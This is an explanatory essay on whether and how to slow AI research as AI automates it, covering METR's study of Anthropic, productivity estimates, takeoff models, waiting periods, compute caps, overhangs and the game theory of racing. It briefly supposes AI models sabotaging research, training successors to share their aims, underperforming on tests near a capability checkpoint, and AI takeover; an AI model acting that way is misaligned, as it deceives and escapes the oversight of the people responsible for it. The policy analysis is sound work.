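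### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more developed reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI especially slowly.

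On this view, society has time to notice problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. If AI makes it easier to break into computers, for example, governments can help defenders find and repair weaknesses first. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of which its models found. Such repairs protect against any attacker, including one who uses an open-weight model or works in a country outside an agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits on development could concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile.

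Slow adoption in other fields is less reassuring about automated research, because an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day training ends, while a hospital must first satisfy regulators and retrain its staff. Relying on resilience also means assuming that people will survive the first serious failure and can learn from it, an assumption that supporters of a halt reject. Defenders also need time to make repairs, which a slowdown would give them.

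Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Both groups agreed that a much stronger general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also thought that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

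## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

From August to October 2026, investigators from the evaluator METR worked at Anthropic, where they could look for early signs of an intelligence explosion. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Nobody has reported a secret intelligence explosion, but if METR is right, the feedback that worries supporters of pacing has begun. It could still fade, and Anthropic allowed only part of METR's evidence to be published.

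### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

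The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number so that researchers can compare models of different generations. They found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly a speedup, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR settled on about 2 but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

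METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. On a simple reading of the 80% figure, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate, compared with 1.9 times for all causes together.

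A new method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI fitted several growth curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes their early gains, but a newer method could have had a similar effect since then.

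The estimate also depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The missing models may explain why Epoch AI's index, as Fist and Khan noted, showed no recent speedup as of August.

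Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the points that matter most for predicting what happens next. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR itself did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

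Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private that the speedup from AI was below a factor of 2. In August it publicly reported a large speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

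The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

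### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

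People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Part of the result was due to inexperience with the tools, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with them. But in May METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

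Producing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, because an engineer still has to decide what to test, wait for the experiment to finish and work out what the result means, even if AI cuts the time to write a program from a day to an hour. AI may also use more lines to do the same job, and people ask it for programs they would not have written themselves. For example, METR staff have had AI redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check.

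METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate from the increase in code how much AI has increased research output. He was speaking for himself, and some of his colleagues disagree. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. He used a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Under these assumptions, a researcher's output rises with the square root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research.

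Kwa then adjusted for AI making code wordier. In METR's experiment, programmers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as wordy, the useful increase is about 4.4-fold rather than 8-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, a researcher's output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's overall guess was a factor of about 2.5.

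That figure measures only researchers' output, and research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With the same chips, a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output would make research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). An eightfold increase in code can therefore mean less than a doubling in research speed, even before correcting for wordy or useless code.

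### Bottlenecks

Amdahl's law also limits the gains from AI. Suppose AI makes 60% of research work ten times faster and doesn't change the other 40%. A project that took 100 days would then take 46, with 40 days for the unchanged work and 6 for the rest, so research would be about 2.2 times faster overall. If AI made the same 60% a hundred times faster, the overall speedup would rise only to about 2.5 times, which is the most possible while 40% of the work is unchanged.

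| Share of work AI speeds up | AI ten times faster | AI a hundred times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The largest gains come when AI takes over the last few tasks. A company could therefore see modest speedups for years and then a very large one, if AI can eventually do those tasks.

The calculation too strictly assumes that research always needs its inputs in the same proportions. When chips are scarce but thinking is plentiful, researchers can plan each experiment more carefully. Kwa points out that fixed proportions could not have produced Anthropic's code figures. If coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would let them do at most twice as much of everything, including coding. An eightfold rise in code means that researchers are either using code in place of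 other work or writing a lot of code that adds little.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result. Models improve through more training compute and through compute multipliers, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. For overall progress to double, multipliers must be arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (If each source used to supply half of the progress and one stays the same, the other must triple for the total to double.) Finding multipliers takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, finding multipliers 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Researchers also tend to find the easiest multipliers first, so keeping up the faster pace for months takes still more labour.

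She estimates a factor of about 10, though she is very uncertain. This would be as if every Anthropic researcher lived through ten days for each day that passed outside. The company's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12.

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is far below ten. By Cotra's reasoning, it implies that overall progress is only about 1.3 times as fast, at the low end of what METR considers plausible. Some of the gap exists because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only help with coding. The rest suggests that AI now helps with much more than coding, or that the benchmark index exaggerates the speedup. METR's finding was higher than some specialists expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year.

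### What AI still does badly

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on AI's research skills. METR is known for measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. In June, Anthropic estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months, down from every seven. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could do software tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later the figure was 12 hours.

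For the update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning requires a way to grade results. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

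Anthropic argued in its June essay that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already very good at this work. In one of the company's standard tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. The best Claude model of May 2025 made the code about 3 times faster, and the best of April 2026 made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic argues that even if AI never acquires good research judgement, people could concentrate on choosing directions and steer far more work than before.

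OpenAI's own records show much more mixed results than the benchmarks. Its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures for code and experiments.

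Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He extrapolated METR's measure to the best models of 1 September and got a horizon of nearly 27 hours at 80% reliability. The figure from OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. In an addendum he discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

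These short horizons are consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic, because an agent that fails at half of its three-hour tasks still saves time if the researcher can spot the failures quickly and run several agents at once. But they count against the idea that agents could soon do research without people. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will get ten steps in a row right only about 11% of the time.

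### When a speedup would sustain itself

Doubling the pace of research does not by itself start an explosion, because discoveries get harder to find. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, illustrated this with a toy example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and the ideas in them double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can now run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AIs can write them in two months, and progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down.

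The general version holds the number of chips fixed and assumes that AI does all the research. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. It also doubles the AI workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the last. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling is therefore faster than the last.

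| *r* | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for successive doublings, if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (Davidson's four-paper case) | 1.33 times | 3, 2, 1.3 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 3, 3, 3 months |
| 0.7 (his eight-paper case) | 2.7 times | 3, 4, 5.3 months |

Taken literally, the first row would fit infinitely many doublings into nine months. That is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow progress, and the question is how much more capable AI would be by then. Even in the last row's scenario, Davidson pointed out, a sudden supply of AI researchers could make software progress ten times as fast for a while, until the difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down.

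Evidence on *r* is thin. Davidson cited Epoch AI's analysis of image-recognition software. Doubling the software's efficiency took slightly less than twice as much effort between 2014 and 2016 as between 2012 and 2014, which puts *r* just above 1. But the data were noisy and came from a much narrower kind of AI a decade ago. METR's report of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year is more relevant, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Economists are still studying the question. In July, METR published a guide by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham to a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

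The condition is harder to meet if research depends on experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and the chips are fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers produces only about 1.4 times as much research effort, and *r* would have to exceed 2. Davidson considered this the strongest objection to a very rapid takeoff, though not a decisive one. AI researchers with plenty of time could catch bugs before an experiment started, stop it as soon as the answer was clear and learn more from the results. More efficient software would also reduce the compute that many experiments need.

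He was less worried about the months it takes to retrain a model from scratch. If researchers made training 10,000 times as efficient, a company could train for one month instead of three, using a third of the computation, and still get over 3,000 times the old effect. Some improvements, such as better tools and prompts, require no retraining.

People who look at the same evidence therefore make very different forecasts. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic researchers described "signs of life". A doubled pace of research with people still involved is compatible with *r*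 above or below 1.

### Whether the evidence justifies slowing down

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, read the July statement as making three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. They took all three seriously, but said it was "still unclear" how automation would affect the speed of progress, and thought that limited chips, scarce data or diminishing returns might keep progress at its current rate. They called slowing AI down "a drastic step", given what AI could do for medicine and the economy.

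They therefore recommend preparing now and slowing down only if the danger appears. They want the US government to require more openness about automated research, build up its own expertise and pay for verification technology, among other things. They chose measures that would have few downsides if the risks turned out to be small. They also want officials to define in advance which research activities are too dangerous. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate research gives up little by agreeing to a limit that applies only if it does.

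Waiting until something goes wrong could also produce worse rules. Fist and Khan give the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also hold back useful applications. One of their aims, extending the American lead, is hard to reconcile with the others. A reader objected that keeping a lead presumably means pushing ahead with the research that Fist and Khan want the government to be ready to restrain.

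Their evidence ran only to August, before METR's study of Anthropic. A doubled pace, mostly due to AI, makes it much harder to treat the effect of automation as unknown and strengthens the case for settling the thresholds soon. That pace is still well short of the scenario they fear most, in which jumps as large as the one to Mythos arrive every week or every day. Most of the evidence that would show whether Anthropic is heading there is in the part of METR's report that the company redacted. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

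## How much time a limit would buy

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, a simulation in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, to test the effect of keeping each new AI model out of that research for a fixed period. A 60-day wait, which sounds severe if AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, delayed superintelligence by 126 days. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days.

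### Why a waiting period buys so little

During the wait, researchers keep using the best model that has already finished its own wait, and that model is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.4 times as fast. In 60 days, researchers would do 144 days' worth of unaided work with the new model, but they do 120 with the old one. They are 24 days' work behind when the wait ends, and they make that up in 10 days with the new model (24 ÷ 2.4). In general, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w* × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed) days.

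| How much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one | Days lost to a 60-day wait |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10 |
| 1.5 times | 20 |
| 2 times | 30 |
| 4 times | 45 |
| 10 times | 54 |

The losses add up over many models. Eleven successive models, each 1.2 times as useful as the last, would take research from twice its unaided speed to about 15 times, with 110 days lost in total. This calculation is far cruder than Gould and Bostock's simulation but gives a similar total. Häggström calculated that six 14-day waits would delay research by 84 days, but he counted every wait in full. If each model were 1.2 times as useful as the last, those waits would delay research by only 14 days.

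Lifland and his colleagues, who built the takeoff model, ran a similar test. In it, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and delayed AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delayed the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of wide distributions. They also don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's result, because both groups used the same project's modelling.

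The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In a variant of the model, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits this taste into two skills. One is finding changes that still work at full scale, which gives quick feedback. The other is telling whether a better score means a better model in real use, which is much harder to train. Letting the harder skill improve by only half a standard deviation a year moved the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is nearly five times the 126-day effect estimated for a 60-day wait, so the estimate should not be treated as precise.

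In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait gained 2.1 days for each day waited, compared with 2.6 for a 14-day wait. If longer waits gained about two days for each day, a company would have to wait six months per model to give the world an extra year. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a longer wait, with companies allowed to use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

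### Designing the wait

A company improves its model continually, so a rule has to specify when each new wait starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers save snapshots of a model throughout training and send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each one. The company could use a snapshot only for safety testing until a set number of days after the auditor received its fingerprint. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as misbehaviour in swarms of agents, take longer to show up.

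The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any snapshot was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company could not avoid the rule by making many small upgrades, since the upgrades would add up. Training could continue during the wait. annawang rejected a stricter version that would have blocked further training, partly because it would encourage developers to save fewer snapshots for testing.

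Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have been using a model for 90 days before it can help build its successor. He thinks wide use would help developers find and correct alignment problems. This condition could slow research much more. If a company tested a model for a month before releasing it, the total wait would be about four months, and Anthropic's present pause on general releases would keep its new models out of research altogether. But the rule would also give a company in a hurry a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready.

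Counting only the days of progress lost understates how much a wait helps safety. In the example above, the company loses 10 days of progress, but evaluators get 60 days to examine the new model before it works on the next one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also point out that a wait delays when models become able to sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims.

### Capping research compute

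A cap on research compute would slow research at once, even before a better model appears. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an example company that spends 66% of its computing power on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. Under their proposal, the company would have to move most of the research share to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

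Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives computing power an exponent of 0.45, shows why the effect is so large. Cutting from 66% to 15% leaves 23% of the original computing power. If researchers did as much work as before, research would run at about half speed (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52). The drop would probably be larger, because the cap also covers the chips that run AI agents for capabilities research.

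Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another reason to limit experiment compute. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did so in proportion to the speedup, AI would account for less than half of the recent acceleration, rather than the 80% that METR guessed. Limiting experiment compute would then slow research more than METR's figure implies, though the argument depends on what Anthropic had an incentive to do.

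A percentage cap weakens as a company buys more chips. Suppose its computing power grows by 180% a year, as in ronbodkin's model. After about 17 months, 15% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one, and the company would run as many experiments as before the cap. To prevent this, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or set a fixed amount.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judged the cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, the cap for its immediate effect and the waiting period for the longer term. They were responding to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who preferred to block the internal use of new models. They thought the difference was small enough that advocates should push for whichever rule was significantly more feasible.

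A company could get around a cap most obviously by calling capabilities research something else. A project that makes a model better at following instructions, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities against the cap, even if it also helped safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. A company could also rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of its accounts, or train on the answers its models give to customers.

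In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues proposed a way to avoid judging every project. A company would have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. It would also have to publish almost all the code and results of its safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would be sharing that work with its competitors.

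Waiting periods, like caps, are vulnerable to hidden chips. A company could run its new model on hidden chips and use it for research from the first day. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that almost any limit on the inputs to research requires somebody to know what all of a company's chips are being used for.

### Capping training compute

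Limiting the size of training runs leaves researchers free to look for compute multipliers. In Cotra's simplified account, larger training runs and multipliers each supplied half of all progress before AI began to help, and multipliers now arrive three times as fast. If the size of training runs were frozen, progress would still be 1.5 times as fast as it was before AI's help. The cap would matter less as AI got better at finding multipliers.

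Postponing a training run gains even less time. Lifland and his colleagues estimated that a six-week delay to pretraining, like the one Anthropic announced, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although they think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

A training cap is still useful to a government that wants a near-total halt, provided the government also restricts research that would get around the cap, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

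### Checkpoints and how to measure capability

A checkpoint delays a company only once its model reaches the threshold. The delay could then last a week or many years, depending on how hard it is to show that the model is safe, so it can't be estimated as a single number. If the threshold is too high, the company may use a dangerous model in its research before reaching the checkpoint. A company might also stop training just below the threshold and run many more copies of the model instead.

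Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think a related rule would be ideal if governments could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's activities, and the company would have to keep that risk below a ceiling, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that ceiling for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²), so a low monthly ceiling can still allow a high yearly risk. They warn that relying on such subjective estimates would give an incompetent or malicious government more room to do harm.

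Rules based on capability need a way to measure it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests that companies cannot train for, and would tighten or loosen the compute shares according to the results. An index is convenient for tracking overall progress, but an average can hide a particular danger, such as a model becoming much better at breaking into computers while its other scores barely change. Small technical choices also matter. METR's analyses of Anthropic's progress gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, so if a law limited the growth of an index, the same company could comply under one method and far exceed the limit under another.

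Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested, has some advantages over test scores. It changes smoothly, whereas scores on an easy test reach a maximum. Developers can also predict it fairly well from the size of a planned training run, so an official could apply a limit before training starts. But a company could manipulate it. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 90% each time. Its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. If the developer lowers the model's confidence to 60%, perplexity rises to 1.67, which makes the model look weaker even though it still ranks the same word first and is no less capable. An evaluator with full access could probably undo a simple adjustment, but a subtler one built in during training would be harder to spot.

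A waiting period based on a model's age avoids much of this trouble. A rule that researchers may use only models at least nine months old requires a reliable date for each model, but no agreement on how capable the models are.

| Limit | What it slows | How a company might dodge it | What someone must measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Research with new models | Hidden chips | When the company trained each model | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
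| 60-day wait | Research with new models | Hidden chips | When the company trained each model | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on research compute | Experiments and research agents | Relabelled projects, outside chips | What every chip is doing | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | One training run | Better methods by the time it starts | When the run starts | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
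| Cap on training compute | Growth in the size of runs | Compute multipliers | The size of each run | No comparable estimate |
| Checkpoint | Models past a threshold | Staying just below it, poor scores on purpose | Capability and evidence of safety | Anything from nothing to many years |

The estimates refer to different milestones, and all of them come from the AI Futures Project or its takeoff model. The ranking of the limits is probably more reliable than the number of days.

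### When lifting a limit causes a jump

A limit can also create an overhang, meaning unused potential such as stockpiled chips. When the limit ends, this overhang could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The size of the jump depends on what kept accumulating while the limit was in force.

Suppose a government freezes the size of training runs for two years while companies keep buying chips and their computing power grows by 180% a year. When the freeze ends, a company can immediately start a run nearly eight times as large as the limit allowed (2.8² ≈ 7.8), so the public would get two years' growth in one step. Training a model also takes far more computation than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained the new model could run a very large number of copies as soon as it was finished. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats this difference as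 one influence on how quickly developers use up an overhang.

If a cap on research compute were lifted, a company that went from using 15% of its chips for research back to 66% would have 4.4 times as many for experiments. By Greenblatt's rule, its research would immediately become about twice as fast. Its capabilities would not jump that day, since researchers would still have to do the experiments. Ending a 60-day waiting period would have an even smaller effect, because the company would have only the last two months' models in reserve.

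A pause might create almost no overhang if it stopped companies from building up their resources. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to frighten investors and end the growth in AI spending. Only the slow improvement of chips would then drive progress, which would stay slow long after the pause ended. wolajacy considers this a reason not to pause, because it might mean never building superintelligence, but the same prediction could somewhat reassure people who fear a jump in AI capabilities after a pause.

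Larsen and Dean's cap would probably preserve more investment, because companies would use the freed chips to serve paying customers. Companies would keep accumulating chips, and could switch them back to research within days of the cap ending. So a limit that does little harm to investors may leave a larger overhang.

Governments can reduce the jump by lifting a limit gradually. In the training example, they could double the permitted size of a run every six months, which would spread the eightfold increase over a year and a half and give evaluators time to study a model at each size. This works only if companies and countries keep to the schedule after the strict limit ends.

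### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei argues for slowing down now rather than in 2023 because researchers can learn from current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues more generally that time during the rise of very powerful AI may be worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on the systems that matter and governments tend to act only after such systems appear.

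If that is right, a month gained while AI is automating research could do more good than a month gained several years earlier. But the argument also gives people a reason to wait for more informative, and therefore more dangerous, models before they slow down. And the extra month helps only if companies use it for safety work.

AI could do much of the alignment research. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow, and has high hopes for automated ones. He argues that time would matter even if AIs did nearly all the work, because each stage of development would have to last long enough for them to do it. He also thinks a limit should leave room for alignment research, which is difficult when the same experiments can improve capabilities. Anthropic's waiting period does this fairly well because it does not cover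 safety work.

The distinction ronbodkin draws between easy- and hard-to-train skills probably applies to safety research too. Agents can try many fixes for a failure that people already know how to measure. They could do this in Anthropic's April experiment because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Training agents to judge which research is worth doing is likely to be harder, because nobody can grade that judgement quickly.

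During a 60-day wait, thousands of agents could test fixes for known failures, but people would probably still have to decide which failures to look for and whether a fix would work on a more capable model. Buying more chips does not speed up those decisions much, which is a good reason to want a delay of months or years rather than just more computing power for safety.

An economic model, by contrast, found little added benefit from slowing capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under more optimistic assumptions, without delaying any new capability. Also cutting capabilities research improved the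 result by less than one percentage point in the cases Gan tested. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to the risks of existing models.

Gan chose the starting probabilities of 75% and 25% and assumed that extra computing power produces knowledge that makes later AI safer. If good judgement is scarcer than computing power, extra chips would improve safety less than Gan calculates, and time would be more valuable. Even in the better of Gan's two results, the chance of catastrophe is 14%.

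Larsen and Dean would use the year that their cap might provide to set up a longer-lasting arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's halt. They do not expect researchers to solve alignment in that time, and they think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

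## Why no company or country slows alone

A waiting period or a compute cap slows AI research only if all the leading developers accept it, and the leaders of at least two have said they would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to mean that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

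### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

If its rival slows, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Each developer therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race between countries as the same kind of dilemma, in which a country that pauses alone becomes less secure relative to an opponent that keeps going.

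If racing is dangerous for the racer too, the lone racer's payoff might fall from 4 to 2. A developer would then do better to slow if its rival slows (3 rather than 2) and to race if its rival races (1 rather than 0). It would be stable for both to slow or for both to race, because neither developer would gain by changing course alone. This is a coordination game, like the middle case in Grace's 2022 essay.

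In the coordination game, a developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to slow. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If the danger lowers the lone racer's payoff only to 2.5 instead of 2, *p* has to be above two thirds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that both sides will race however bad a catastrophe would be, because it would hit everyone no matter who caused it and so doesn't affect either side's choice. This holds only when a developer expects its rival to race, since the danger then exists anyway and holding back only gives up the benefits of winning. If the rival is holding back, a developer that races creates the danger itself. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still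 disagree about racing if they expect different things of the rival.

### What changes the game

Whether racers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends most directly on their beliefs about risk. Suppose mutual restraint gives each side 3, while a lone racer gets 4 if all goes well and 0 in a catastrophe. Racing alone then has a lower expected payoff than mutual restraint only if the chance of catastrophe is above 25%. If the racer counts a catastrophe as −10, the threshold falls to just over 7%. A government that puts the chance at 1% is in a prisoner's dilemma on either assumption, even if the companies it regulates think they are in a coordination game.

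*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a more realistic model. Two firms that care only about profit can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. The paper compares two outcomes, racing and pacing. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both are stable at medium risk, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high. Faster safety research favours pacing, but in one version of the model racing remained possible even when safety research advanced almost as fast as AI could.

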